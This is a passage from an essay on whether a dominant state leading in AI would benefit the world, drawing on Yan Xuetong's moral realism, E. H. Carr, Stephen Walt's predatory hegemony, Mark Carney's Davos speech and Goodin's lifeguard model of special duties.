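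A coalition could still be a sensible first step, since a few friendly governments can agree faster than nearly two hundred. Ryan admits that verification is hard. Negotiators spent a decade on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. That failure is a reason to doubt both his hopes for the United Nations and the assumption that a dominant democracy will support rules that bind itself.

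Aschenbrenner and Ryan both appeal to the history of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner stresses that the United States offered civilian technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons and backed the offer with its military power, while Ryan stresses that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections covered rivals as well as friends. Both are right about the treaty, which almost every country joined even though it let five of them keep their weapons. But the countries without nuclear weapons had helped negotiate it and won a formal promise of disarmament in return. In Amodei's plan, by contrast, like-minded democracies would start the coalition, and other countries could join later by meeting its standards.

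## Chinese moral realism: humane authority against hegemony

Most arguments for a democratic lead in AI treat a dominant China as the outcome to avoid. Yan Xuetong, a political scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks China could lead the world better than the United States has, but only if its government behaves more morally at home and abroad than it does now.

Yan is a realist, which means he thinks states compete for power because no government stands above them. But he argued in *How China Can Defeat America* (2011) that morality helps decide who wins. He took this idea from Chinese philosophers who wrote before 221 BCE, while rival kingdoms were still fighting over the country. His combination of realism with these older ideas became known as moral realism.

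### Xunzi's three kinds of leading state

Xunzi, a philosopher of the third century BCE, classified leading states by how they treated others. Yan translates Xunzi's three terms as humane authority (*wang*), hegemony (*ba*) and tyranny (*qiang*).

A humane authority follows moral principles towards everyone, so it attracts supporters even in enemy states. A hegemon keeps its promises to its own people and its allies, but it often ignores morality in other respects and uses violence against states outside its alliance. Only its allies support it. A tyranny relies on force and intrigue. It can conquer territory, but nobody supports it willingly.

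Hegemony in Yan's sense therefore has some merit, because a hegemon is reliable. According to Kallio (2026), in *China's ancient statecraft and the future of the global order*, Xunzi thought that an alliance under one dominant state was better than no order at all, and that a hegemon with good advisers might develop into a true king. Mencius, another Confucian, approved only of true kings.

Chinese state media use the word "hegemony" much more harshly. In the Global Times article *How is 'predatory hegemony' bringing US itself internal and external crises?*, Fudan University professor Zhang Jiadong (2026) accuses the United States of treating its allies as cash machines. A state that did this would not be a hegemon in Yan's sense, because it would be breaking faith with its allies.

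### Duke Huan keeps a promise

Yan's examples of hegemony include five ancient rulers whom Xunzi called lords-protector. In *How Do Xunzi and Kautilya Ponder Interstate Politics?*, Yan cites Xunzi's claim that they rose from backward states to dominate the others mainly because people could trust them.

One of them was Duke Huan, who ruled the state of Qi in the seventh century BCE with the help of his minister Guan Zhong. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote nearly six centuries later, a man from the defeated state of Lu drew a dagger on the duke at a peace meeting and made him promise to return the land he had taken. The duke later wanted to break his promise, but Guan Zhong persuaded him to keep it, and other rulers began to trust Qi.

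The duke fits Yan's definition of a hegemon well. He was willing to take a weaker neighbour's land by force, but he kept an agreement even when he lost something by it. It is less clear that trust made Qi powerful, because Qi was already one of the larger and richer states. Xunzi's list also includes King Goujian of Yue, who is famous for pretending to submit to the king of Wu and then destroying him. Yan concedes that Xunzi's arguments do not apply to every case, because Xunzi never set out the conditions under which they hold.

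### Trust and double standards

In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), Yan expanded the three types into four. The blogger alicemaz explains in *china's rise and xunist realism* that Yan sorts leaders by whether other states can trust them and whether they apply the same standard to everyone.

| | One standard for all states | Different standards for different states |
|---|---|---|
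| **Trustworthy** | Humane authority | Hegemony |
| **Untrustworthy** | Tyranny | Anemocracy |

A tyrant is consistent because it applies the law of the jungle to everyone. Under anemocracy, literally "rule by wind", a leading state behaves erratically, bullying weak states but giving way to strong ones. A hegemon has a double standard, though not necessarily a hypocritical one, since it may openly treat its allies better than other states. Larson (2020), in *Can China Change the International System?*, stresses that a humane authority follows the same norms towards its rivals as towards its friends.

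Yan counts Franklin Roosevelt as a humane authority but put Trump in the lowest category after Trump's first year in office, alicemaz reports. In 2011 Yan called the United States the world's leading hegemonic power. A country's type can therefore change with its leaders, so Yan's theory gives no permanent answer to whether American dominance is benevolent.

Benevolent hegemony, as Americans use the term, could fall into either of Yan's top two categories, humane authority or hegemony. Kristol and Kagan wanted the United States to protect its allies and undermine hostile dictatorships, which would be hegemony in Yan's sense if the United States kept its promises. Ikenberry's ideal leader comes closer to humane authority because it accepts rules that limit its power. To qualify fully, it would have to apply those rules as fairly to China as to Britain.

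### How a weaker state could overtake a stronger one

Yan wants to explain how a rising state can displace a dominant one that is still ahead in wealth, technology and military strength. Gilpin explained why dominant states decline, but Yan thinks such theories don't show why one challenger succeeds when others fail.

Yan's answer is better leadership. A government that reforms its country more effectively than the dominant state's government will narrow the gap in resources. If it also keeps its promises and treats others fairly, other states will have more reason to follow it. He thinks they will also copy the leading state's behaviour, so its good conduct can gradually change what states expect of one another.

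Yan put rough numbers on part of this argument in a 2011 book. Kallio explains that Yan scores hard power (military and economic) and soft power (cultural and political) from 1 to 3, then multiplies the two scores. A humane authority scores 3 for soft power, a hegemon 2 and a tyranny 1.

A hegemon with the maximum hard power therefore has a total of 3 × 2 = 6. A humane authority with hard power of 2 also reaches 6, and any increase above that puts it ahead. But if its hard power is 1, its total is 3, the same as a tyranny's and lower than any hegemon's. A good reputation can make up for some military and economic weakness, but not a great deal.

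The scores illustrate Yan's claim without testing it. He gives every humane authority the highest mark for soft power, so he assumes the advantage he needs to demonstrate.

Yan's practical advice reflects the need for hard power. In 2011 he noted that the United States had more than 50 formal military allies and China had none, and he urged China to win more "high-quality friends" by protecting weaker states. In *Urging China to Adopt a More Assertive Foreign Policy* (2016), he said that China should cut economic aid, give more military aid and consider bases in allied countries, because loans and grants could not change the nature of a relationship. This is largely advice on how to become a hegemon as he defines the term. According to Kallio, by 2019 Yan was treating hegemony and humane authority as complementary, since a moral state still needs power and reliable partners.

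A rising state may also find it hard to take over as leader. Yan and Fang (2024) argue in *Interstate Leadership, Moral Realism, and their Critics* that a declining hegemon struggles to keep paying for common goods, while its challenger cannot yet pay as much and provokes hostility if it asks to lead. The world may then have no leader, as Kindleberger thought had happened between the world wars.

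Yan's recent evidence concerns the choices of individual leaders. In *Actors vs. Theaters* (2025), he notes that after Trump imposed a 50 per cent tariff on India, Narendra Modi's government moved from confrontation with China towards cooperation. The balance of power had not changed, so Yan attributes the shift to the leaders. This is reasonable evidence that a dominant state can drive its partners away, but it does not show that moral leadership attracts them, because China gained without having to behave any better.

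Leadership is also hard to judge separately from its results. *Ideal Morality and Realist Interest of Moral Realism* (He, 2024) praises the theory for explaining changes in power, norms and international order with one main variable, political leadership. But if a country's rise is the only evidence of good leadership, the theory cannot be proved wrong. For a fair test, researchers would have to rate governments before anyone knew how well their countries would do.

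### Is it morality or just reliability?

Yan writes that realism approaches morality "from an instrumental perspective", as a way to gain power. Feng Zhang, who suggested the name "moral realism", thinks this makes Yan's idea of morality too narrow. In *The Conception of Morality in Moral Realism* (2024), Zhang objects that Yan judges a government's morality by how well its policies serve the nation's interests and capabilities, which leaves out justice and care for others. By this standard, hegemony counts as moral only because the hegemon is reliable.

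Other states might not care about a leading power's motives, since a small country that needs protection gains from any reliable ally. Yan also has a practical reason to start with reliability, because he thinks a leading power can keep its promises more easily than it can help others generously.

Xunzi's hegemons kept their agreements even when they saw a chance to profit by deceiving their allies. A purely instrumental leader would do the same only if its reputation were worth more than the profit. That could often be true while it needed followers, but a state strong enough to manage without them would have much less reason to keep its word.

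Yan follows the American realist Hans Morgenthau in refusing to treat one nation's values as universal, but he assumes that some moral principles are common to all nations. Xiong, Peterson and Braumoeller (2024), in *Reconceptualizing International Order*, reply that people disagree about what justice requires and that powerful states could define justice to suit themselves.

In 2016, Yan was asked whether a humane authority would punish North Korea for testing a nuclear weapon. He called punishment a "Western hegemonic idea" and thought the fair solution was for China and the United States to guarantee North Korea's security in return for disarmament. That is a serious proposal, but South Koreans and Japanese living within range of the weapons might not consider it fair.

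Yan expects great powers to obey international rules more strictly than weaker states do. Xiong and colleagues see this as a real difference from orders in which a hegemon imposes its values on others, because Yan's leading state must follow moral rules itself before promoting them. But his theory includes no institution that could force it to. In domestic government, he admires the officials of ancient China who could criticise the emperor to his face without punishment, and he thinks they corrected strategic mistakes more efficiently than free speech does. Foreign governments would have no such officials within the humane authority. They could withdraw their support, but this would help them little if no other state could protect them.

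Despite his differences with American neoconservatives, Yan resembles them in relying more on the leader's character than on institutions. The policy analyst Mark Leonard once called him a "neo-comm", according to The Diplomat's *China's Liberal Hawk*.

Yan answered his critics in *Moral Realism on Interstate Leadership in Response to Critics* (2024), the last chapter of a debate volume he edited with Fang Yuanyuan. He wrote that their questions had made him realise how much people confuse leadership among states with leadership inside a country. A national leader works within a hierarchy, while an international leader deals with states that have no government above them. He therefore thought his critics needed a clearer account of interstate leadership, including its "relative morality" and how to measure its quality.

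This distinction gives Yan a partial answer to Zhang. It may be sensible to ask less of a state in how it treats foreigners than in how it treats its own citizens. But Yan cannot separate the two completely, because he also says humane authority must begin at home, with a society that people abroad want to imitate.

### The record of imperial China

Qin's victory over the other ancient Chinese states is awkward for the theory, because Qin was the least moral kind of power. Kallio retells a story in which Qin's chief minister boasts to Xunzi about the state's military success. Xunzi replies that Qin lives in constant danger because the other states may unite against it. A few decades later, in 221 BCE, Qin completed its conquest of them all.

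Yan replies that Qin's rule collapsed after about 15 years, whereas Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty, which followed, reigned for more than 50 by combining strict government with Confucian soft power. Tyrannical states may indeed be better at conquering than at lasting. But Emperor Wu also conquered parts of present-day Vietnam and Korea, so his reign is odd evidence for leading without force.

Kallio thinks imperial China was Confucian only in appearance, since its rulers kept Qin's severe laws and punishments while praising benevolence. Xiong and colleagues complain more broadly that Chinese theorists often present dynasties such as the Zhou and the Ming as models of moral leadership and play down their use of coercion. The Ming, for instance, occupied Vietnam for two decades in the fifteenth century. This history leaves Yan with few convincing examples of humane authority, though it doesn't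 prove that humane authority is impossible.

### Whether China meets the standard now

Yan wrote in 2019 that humane authority requires a government to practise at home the values it promotes abroad, and that the Chinese government was "conflicted in this regard". In the same book, he said that China's government and people lacked a shared ideology. He also says that Chinese official documents and speeches have never quoted Xunzi, so readers should not mistake Yan's theory for government policy.

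He is more forgiving about China's treatment of its neighbours. In 2016 he said that China's policy in the South China Sea was meant only to protect its own interests, and that just two of its more than 30 neighbours had major disputes with it there. The Diplomat points out that China had threatened to attack both of them, the Philippines and Vietnam, over oil drilling. It also cites a survey in which about half of South Koreans named China as the greatest threat to peace on the Korean Peninsula, and a third named North Korea. China had punished South Korea for hosting an American missile defence system.

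A humane authority would not threaten weaker states over disputed waters. China may not even qualify as a hegemon in Yan's sense, because it has so few allies to keep its commitments to. In 2016 he counted Pakistan as China's only real ally and noted that in 2013 Beijing had publicly denied having an alliance with North Korea, despite a treaty signed in 1961.

China has still won diplomatic support. Kallio reports that over a hundred countries, mostly poorer ones, have endorsed its position that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China. He leaves open whether they were responding to its political appeal or its economic power. He also finds China currently much more predictable than the United States, though he thinks China has yet to earn other countries' trust.

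### Beijing's promises about AI

The Chinese government makes its own case that China is a better kind of great power, and that case now extends to AI. In February 2023 its foreign ministry accused the United States of hegemony, including in technology. That October, Xi Jinping announced an initiative on AI governance that opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. The Global Governance Initiative of 2025 promises sovereign equality and lists AI among the areas that most urgently need international rules. Kallio finds little to criticise in its wording apart from a lack of concrete proposals, but he notes that China's global initiatives also protect its core interests, including Communist Party rule. Sovereign equality would do little to protect people whose own governments use AI to repress them.

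Some Chinese conduct matches the promises, above all the release of open-weight models. But the companies have commercial reasons for this and could withhold the weights of later models.

China has also used its own control over technology. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and extended them to some goods made abroad. In November it suspended these controls for a year. Chinese officials could defend them as a response to American restrictions on chips, and a hegemon in Yan's sense might well retaliate in this way. But a humane authority would have to follow the same rule it demands of the United States. Larson (2024), in *Moral Realism and Sino-American Relations*, expects the two countries to compete for status mostly through economics and advanced technology, so other governments will have many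 chances to see whether China follows that rule.

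## The sceptical case that dominant states serve themselves first

Washington and Beijing both say that their leadership is good for the rest of the world. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the British historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr argued that powers satisfied with the existing order often believe such claims because they mistake their own interest in preserving that order for an interest that every country shares. He called this belief the doctrine of the harmony of interests.

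### How a government can sincerely confuse its interests with the world's

Carr wrote, in a passage cited by E-International Relations, that nineteenth-century British statesmen saw that free trade made Britain prosperous and concluded that it did the same for the whole world. Germany and the United States, which were trying to build industries against British competition, preferred tariffs. Carr was just as suspicious of appeals to peace, which could come from countries that wanted to keep the existing order without having to fight for it or from countries that wanted to change it without having to fight.

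Carr wrote that privileged groups invoke the harmony of interests "in perfect sincerity", a line quoted in Domsalla's *The Twenty Years’ Crisis Precis*. A British minister who believed in free trade never had to choose between his principles and his country's exports, so he had no reason to find out which he cared about more. The belief that interests harmonise can also be partly true. Carr allowed that one group may be so dominant that its interests are, in a sense, those of the whole community. This resembles Hamada's example of a lord of the manor whose roads the small farmers use for free.

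Sincerity can make a leader harder to deal with. *E.H. Carr and the Realities of World Politics* (Schwarz, 2015) contrasts the German chancellor Bismarck, who advised statesmen to dress up their country's interests in the language of justice, with Woodrow Wilson, who said that American principles were "the principles of mankind and must prevail". Bismarck knew which interests he was protecting and could bargain over them, whereas someone who thinks he is acting for mankind has less reason to compromise. But critics can shame a sincere government by showing that it has broken its own principles, which would not have worked well on Bismarck.

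Carr's argument has a weakness that also matters for comparing the United States with China, which is that someone who sees every moral claim as a cover for interests can miss real differences between governments. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, Korab-Karpowicz objects that politicians can misuse universal values without those values being false. Free trade might have been good for the world even though British manufacturers profited from it. Carr also treated Nazi Germany as an ordinary country that concessions could satisfy. Peter Wilson (2009), in *E.H. Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*, notes that the war soon made this look rash.

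Carr accepted some forms of dominance. He thought a new international order would need "an ascendancy which is generally accepted as tolerant and unoppressive", or at least as better than any practicable alternative. In his view, the countries that profited most would have to make concessions to those that profited least.

### Suez, spheres of influence and gold

On a realist view, a dominant state supplies public goods while it gains from them, exempts itself from rules that get in its way, and changes policy when a different one would benefit it more. Such a state can still do much good, though in Snidal's coercive strand it may make others pay for it. American history before 2025 has many examples of this behaviour, but each can also be interpreted more charitably.

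In 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. President Eisenhower pressed them to withdraw, partly by refusing to support the pound. A defender of American leadership can say that he held his country's closest friends to the rule against aggression, as Yan would expect of a humane authority. A sceptic would answer that Eisenhower also feared losing Arab countries to the Soviet Union, so enforcing the rule served American interests. Two years earlier in Guatemala, where the rule conflicted with those interests, the CIA helped overthrow an elected government.

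American officials have also applied a double standard to spheres of influence, regions where a great power expects its neighbours to defer to it. As vice-president, Joe Biden said that the United States would not recognise any nation's sphere of influence. Schwarz complains that Washington did not even notice its own sphere, which reached further than any in history. Defenders reply that countries such as Poland asked to join NATO, while the Soviet Union had held Eastern Europe with tanks. This is a good defence of the American role in Europe, but it applies poorly to Central America.

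The best-documented case is Richard Nixon's decision in August 1971 to suspend the Bretton Woods promise to redeem dollars for gold. By then, according to a contemporary account that Fortune (2016) republished, foreigners held three times as many dollars as the United States could redeem. Nixon resisted suspending the promise because he feared the political damage. But on 9 August, news that a congressional subcommittee wanted a devaluation set off speculation against the dollar, and within three days he had agreed to suspend it. He announced the suspension on Sunday 15 August "to an unsuspecting world", in the words of the Economic History Society's *Ending Bretton Woods*. He also placed a 10 per cent surcharge on imports, which he lifted in December after other rich countries had agreed to raise the value of their currencies.

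In *On Mark Carney and the Fate of Liberal Economies*, Skidelsky (2026) argues that the United States "sabotaged the system it was underwriting". He says it created too many dollars in the 1960s to pay for NATO, the Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programmes, and then put its national interest before global stability. The Nixon Foundation blames the end of the dollar's convertibility into gold on inflation, payments deficits and a dwindling gold supply that Nixon inherited. In *Nixon Ends Convertibility of U.S. Dollars to Gold and Announces Wage/Price Controls*, Ghizoni likewise presents the decision as a response to a looming run on gold.

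The defenders are right about the suspension of gold convertibility. The United States had enough gold to cover only a third of the claims, so it could not have honoured them all, and consulting other governments first might have started a run. The import surcharge is harder to excuse. It made other countries pay part of the cost of an adjustment that American spending had helped make necessary, and they had little choice because they needed the American market.

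These cases also show how hard the sceptical view is to refute. A sceptic can explain almost any generous act by some long-term advantage. The Marshall Plan, for example, strengthened Western Europe against the Soviet Union. A fairer test is whether a dominant state ever gives up a lot for little in return. The programme against AIDS that President George W. Bush began in 2003 probably passes. It paid for the treatment of millions of people, mostly in African countries that had little to offer the United States. Dominant states may therefore put their own interests first and still sometimes act for the benefit of others.

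### Walt's predatory hegemon

Walt, a realist at Harvard, thinks every great power takes advantage of its rivals, but some treat their allies better than others. A benevolent hegemon places unfair burdens on its allies only when it has to, because it expects to be safer and richer if they prosper. A predatory hegemon exploits allies and adversaries alike, and wants the larger share of every deal.

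Suppose the United States can choose between two agreements with an ally. Under the first, the United States gains 20 and the ally gains 30. Under the second, the United States gains 10 and the ally loses 5. By Walt's definition, a predatory hegemon prefers the second, even though both countries would do better under the first. A merely selfish state would take the first. Predation in this sense is therefore worse than the self-interest Kindleberger's critics had in mind, since it can sacrifice the dominant state's own gains.

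Walt divides American conduct since 1945 into three periods. During the Cold War the United States was benevolent towards its close allies in Europe and Asia because it needed them to contain the Soviet Union. After 1991 it became careless and overconfident, but it directed its hostility at adversaries. Under Donald Trump, especially since 2025, it has become predatory. Earlier predatory powers include Athens, which dominated weaker Greek cities, and the European colonial empires.

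His main evidence comes from tariffs. In July 2025 Trump put a 40 per cent tariff on Brazil in a failed attempt to win a pardon for his ally Jair Bolsonaro, the country's former president. The European Union accepted a one-sided trade deal the same month, hoping he would keep supporting Ukraine. Japan and South Korea promised to invest in the United States in return for lower tariffs. When the province of Ontario broadcast an advertisement criticising his tariffs, Trump raised those on Canada by another ten per cent. His administration also threatened countries that supported a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and governments postponed the vote on it for a year.

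Trump has also sought other countries' territory. He wants to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and has talked about making Canada the 51st American state and reoccupying the Panama Canal zone. In December 2025 Danish military intelligence warned that the United States no longer ruled out using force, even against allies. Threats to take an ally's land are stronger evidence of predation than the tariffs, because they undermine the security that the alliance is supposed to provide, whereas a government might use tariffs only to get a better trade deal.

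The White House says the policy works, and credits Trump with fairer terms for American farmers and workers and trillions of dollars in foreign investment. Walt replies that the investment is far smaller than claimed and that Americans pay most of the cost of the tariffs. He also rejects the defence that Trump is only making allies contribute more to their own protection, arguing that the tariffs damage their economies and make it harder for them to buy weapons.

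One of his examples concerns AI. Influential people in the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere bought billions of dollars' worth of digital tokens from a company linked to Trump's family around the time the Emirates obtained special access to advanced American chips. The case illustrates the risk that officials who control access to any excludable good may ask for something for themselves, though the timing does not prove an exchange.

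### Why the strategy might fail

Walt expects predatory hegemony to work for a time and then fail because other countries will reduce their dependence on the United States. China's share of world goods exports has risen from less than 1 per cent in 1950 to about 15 per cent, while the American share has fallen from 16 per cent to 8. Canada wants to double its non-US exports within a decade. The European Union has signed trade agreements with Indonesia, Mexico and a group of South American countries, and Vietnam has expanded its military ties with Russia.

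How much a dominant state can demand from another country depends on that country's alternatives. Suppose good relations with the United States are worth 100 a year to a country, and its next-best arrangement is worth 70. The United States can demand concessions of up to 30 a year before the country does better by leaving. If the country's other ties improve until they are worth 90, the limit falls to 10. If it had no alternative, the limit would be 100.

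Walt's prediction therefore depends on other countries having a rival power, or at least other worthwhile partners, to turn to. A lead in AI that left them without alternatives would remove the pressure he is counting on. In his account of the Cold War, too, the United States treated its allies well in order to contain a rival, the Soviet Union. But his own history suggests that rivals are not the whole explanation, and that who governs the dominant state also matters. The United States had no rival in the 1990s and mostly did not prey on its allies, and it began to do so when China already matched it in many respects.

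Alternatives also take time to develop. Preble, in *Some Thoughts about Power*, concedes that dependence is "sticky", since armies order weapons years in advance and firms cannot easily replace their trading partners. Allies mended relations with Washington after Vietnam and again after Iraq. But he thinks they have begun to pull away this time, citing Poland, which is buying more of its weapons from South Korea. This makes Poland only modestly more independent, because South Korea itself relies on American protection.

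A strategy can fail for the country and still suit the president who adopts it. Suppose the United States took 30 units a year from other states for four years, then only 10 a year because some of them had left. Over twenty years it would collect 280. If it took a steady 15 a year and gave nobody a reason to leave, it would collect 300, but only 60 of that would come in the first four years, compared with 120 under the first strategy. Preble thinks the Trump administration does not care whether its strategy stops working after 2029. If so, the prospect of eventual failure will do little to restrain it.

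### Carney on the bargain

In a speech at Davos on 20 January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, credited American hegemony with helping to provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system, collective security and support for ways of settling disputes. He said that countries like Canada had prospered under this order (transcript in World Economic Forum, *Davos 2026*, 2026).

Mark Carney said that countries such as Canada had known that the story they told about the rules-based international order was partly false. He said the strongest countries exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them, and that how strictly international law was applied depended on who was accused and who was the victim. Carney compared Canada to the greengrocer in an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel. The greengrocer puts a communist slogan in his shop window to avoid trouble, although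 he does not believe it. "This bargain no longer works," Carney said, because great powers were using trade, finance and supply chains to coerce other countries.

Carney's praise for past American leadership supports the defenders of hegemony. It is credible because he had just won an election by standing up to Trump and had strong political reasons to attack the United States. But Canada is rich and was an American ally throughout, and a Guatemalan president might have described the same bargain differently. The speech also supports the sceptics. In Carr's account, dominant powers believed in the harmony of interests. Carney adds that middle powers only pretended to believe in it, so their public support for American leadership was poor evidence of what they thought of it.

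Carney wants middle powers to form different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he said that Canada was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest data centres. He accepted that independence costs money and that a world of national fortresses would be poorer, but thought that countries could share the expense. Skidelsky doubts that these countries can supply everything a dominant state did. He points out that Carney did not say who would now do the job of Kindleberger's leader in a slump.

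### Whether the theory can survive a change of government

One selfish government does not refute the theory that a benevolent hegemon does the world good. Kindleberger blamed the Depression partly on an American government that could have led but refused to. If Trump's policies make the world poorer and more dangerous, that will be further evidence of how much other countries gained from his predecessors. Walt assumes in his own criticism that they did gain.

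This reply defends a claim about what happens while a hegemon is benevolent. Advocates of a single dominant state also need to show that it is likely to stay benevolent, which is much harder. If each new government had an 80 per cent chance of being benevolent, regardless of the last one, the chance of five benevolent governments in a row would be only about 33 per cent. Even at 95 per cent, it would be about 77 per cent.

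Bad governments can also exploit what good ones have built. An ally that has relied on American protection for decades has fewer weapons of its own when a president threatens to withdraw that protection. If, for example, an ally gains 10 from this dependence under each benevolent government and loses 30 under each predatory one, the dependence is worthwhile only if fewer than a quarter of governments are predatory.

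American policy has already reversed several times. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021, and Trump ordered it out again in January 2025. In 2018 he also abandoned the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although Britain, France and Germany wanted to keep it. His supporters thought it a bad deal, and he could legally leave it because the Senate had never ratified it as a treaty. But that would hardly encourage another government to rely on a president's signature.

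Walt attributes the milder conduct of Trump's first term to experienced advisers, such as the defence secretary, James Mattis, who restrained Trump. In his second term Trump chose people for their personal loyalty. If Walt is right, allies' main protection between 2017 and 2021 was a group of advisers whom the president was free to replace.

Skidelsky offers a different explanation, in which the government in office matters less. As he reads Kindleberger, a dominant state cannot tax the countries that benefit from its services, so it gradually loses its trade surpluses and economic strength, and eventually puts itself first. Skidelsky sees Trump as following Nixon in this respect. That may explain the tariffs, since both presidents inherited a trade problem, but it does not explain the demand for Greenland, because acquiring it would not improve the American trade balance.

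Defenders can also argue that elections remove bad governments as well as good ones, whereas a dictator may stay for decades. This is an advantage of a democratic hegemon, but foreigners have to wait for its voters to act. They could still reasonably prefer American dominance if good and bad American governments together did more for them than any realistic alternative, which was Carr's minimum standard. They would be safer if they could also leave when a bad government arrived, but leaving can take longer than waiting for an election. Canada has given itself ten years to double its exports outside the United States, and Americans will vote in at least two presidential elections in that time.

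## Whether benefits to the world can justify a state in favouring itself

A dominant state can put itself first and still leave other countries better off, as Carney said the United States once did for Canada. Many defenders of hegemony think this is enough to justify it. Their argument has a general form that doesn't depend on which state leads:

1. Everyone's interests count equally, wherever they live.
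2. If this state puts itself first, everyone will be better off than they would be otherwise.
3. This state may therefore put itself first.

A state that puts itself first practises national partiality, giving more weight to its own citizens' interests than to equal interests of foreigners. Partiality can be defended on impartial grounds without contradiction. For example, parents are justified in looking after their own children first partly because children do better with devoted parents than they would if every adult cared equally for every child.

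Defenders of hegemony support the second premise in different ways. Hamada's selfish lord builds roads that small farmers can use, Kristol and Kagan believed that American interests and morals almost always coincide, and Amodei expects a democratic coalition to share the benefits of AI with its supporters. The weaker premise that the world gains in total is easier to establish, but some countries might still lose, and they would want to know why they should accept this.

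### Two reasons to favour one's own citizens

A government could also favour its citizens because it thinks it owes them more, whatever happens to anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, it is common sense that people have special duties to their friends, relatives and fellow citizens. Seglow (2010) discusses special duties that rest on the relationship itself rather than on any wider benefit. An official who believes in such duties can put Americans first without showing that foreigners gain, and could defend the Trump administration's AI plan solely on the ground that it promises Americans prosperity and security.

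One can support American leadership in AI for the world's sake or out of special duties to Americans. These views lead to different conclusions if another country could lead better. If good evidence showed that the world would be safer and richer if Japan led, someone who holds the first view should want the United States to help Japan take the lead. An advocate who would refuse, whatever the evidence, is relying on special duties to Americans. Brazilians and Indonesians have no such duties, so they have no reason to find that argument persuasive.

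The idea that we have special duties to particular people can be hard to give up. *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) retells a story from William Godwin, an eighteenth-century English radical. A house is on fire, and its owner has time to save either their mother or a visiting public benefactor. Godwin thought the owner should save the benefactor, and asked what magic there was in the word "my". Few people agree with him, but Goodin thinks arguments from personal attachment apply only weakly to nationality, since most compatriots are strangers.

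Even strong duties to compatriots would not permit everything a dominant state might do. Goodin points out that governments must in some ways treat foreigners better than their own citizens. A government may conscript its citizens or dam a river in a way that harms citizens downstream, but it may not do either to foreigners. When Goodin was writing, American law capped a nuclear operator's liability for an accident at $560 million. He argued that international law would not have recognised the cap if a reactor in Detroit had spread radiation into Canada.

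A state can favour its own citizens by giving them more help than foreigners, or by making foreigners bear burdens for them. The first is much easier to defend. A state that spends its own taxes on its own poor does not make foreigners worse off, whereas Nixon's import surcharge made other countries pay for part of America's economic adjustment.

### Goodin's lifeguard

Goodin offers the best philosophical model for the argument from impartial benefit. He thinks that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, and that special duties are a way of dividing up the work. If hundreds of people on a crowded beach tried to rescue a drowning swimmer, they would get in one another's way, and several people might drown instead of one. It is better to appoint a lifeguard, who has a special duty to the swimmer only because of the appointment. Hospital patients likewise do better with a particular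 doctor than they would if every doctor divided the day equally among all of them.

On this view, national borders determine which government is responsible for protecting each person. The French government looks after French people first because people everywhere do better when each has a government responsible for them, not because French people matter more.

Goodin rejects the alternative idea that a country is a club whose members make sacrifices for one another and share the rewards. Such a club would give full membership to foreign workers who had contributed for years, and would exclude people born with disabilities so severe that they could never contribute. Countries generally do neither, and most people would think it monstrous to exclude disabled people on those grounds.

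Under Goodin's model, a government may press its own citizens' claims only if everyone else has a competent protector too. Similarly, a defence lawyer may fight hard for a client because the other side also has a lawyer, but it would be wrong to do so against someone without one. Refugees have no protector, so they become the responsibility of all states together, like a patient left off every doctor's list by a clerical error. If a government has too few resources to look after its people, richer states should help it or the world should redraw the responsibilities. Goodin concluded that, in the world as it was, giving priority to compatriots was often wrong.

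### Why hegemony strains the model

Under hegemony, the dominant state is like a lawyer with far more money than the other lawyers and considerable influence over the court. Other governments still represent their citizens but may be unable to protect them against the dominant state. All states can follow Goodin's rule at once, just as all parents can look after their own children, but only one state can be dominant. A defender of hegemony is therefore asking for a permission that the other states cannot use.

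Goodin's model, which compares states to lifeguards, can accommodate a very strong state, since stronger swimmers should perhaps take the dangerous rescues. But a strong lifeguard's duty is to the people in the water. A state that justified its power this way would likewise acquire duties to the foreigners it protected, which is an odd basis for putting its own citizens first.

In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons programme while continuing to protect it. If Goodin is right, the United States took over part of the South Korean government's job, much as if one lifeguard had sent another home, and could not justifiably treat South Koreans as somebody else's responsibility when protecting them became inconvenient. The same would apply to a country that kept advanced AI from others and left them unable to defend their hospitals and power grids against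 AI-assisted attacks.

Some critics argued that Goodin's model was absurd because it seemed to imply that a very poor country should volunteer to become a rich one's colony. He replied that this would follow only if the poor country's citizens cared little about governing themselves and the rich country served their interests instead of exploiting them. He thought people find the conclusion absurd because they doubt that both conditions hold. Hegemony stops short of colonial rule, but it raises the same doubts about exploitation and self-government.

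### What a justification from benefits has to show

Defenders of a dominant state have to show more than a rise in world output to answer the doubt about exploitation. The figures below are invented, with current world output set at 100.

| | Leader | Rival | Everyone else | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two powers compete** | 25 | 20 | 55 | 100 |
| **The leader dominates** | 44 | 20 | 56 | 120 |
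| **The rival dominates** | 20 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| **Several states lead jointly** | 33 | 25 | 60 | 118 |

If the leader becomes dominant, world output rises from 100 to 120 units and nobody loses. But the leader gets 19 of the 20 extra units, the rival gets none, and everyone else shares the remaining one.

Whether the leader's dominance is good for the world depends on what it is compared with. Everyone else has 11 more than if the rival dominated, but 4 less than if several states led jointly. A justification has to show that the leader's dominance is better than every realistic alternative, not just the worst one. If joint leadership would collapse within a year, as attempts at cooperation sometimes do, it is not a realistic alternative, and its greater benefits are no objection to the leader.

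World output is also highest, by 2 units, when the leader dominates. That doesn't make dominance best if everyone's interests count equally, because an extra dollar usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Suppose the leader has a tenth of the world's people, the rival a fifth and everyone else the rest. Suppose too that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that a 10 per cent rise does as much good for a poor person as for a rich one. Moving from competition to joint leadership then does nearly twice as much good as moving from competition to dominance by the leader.

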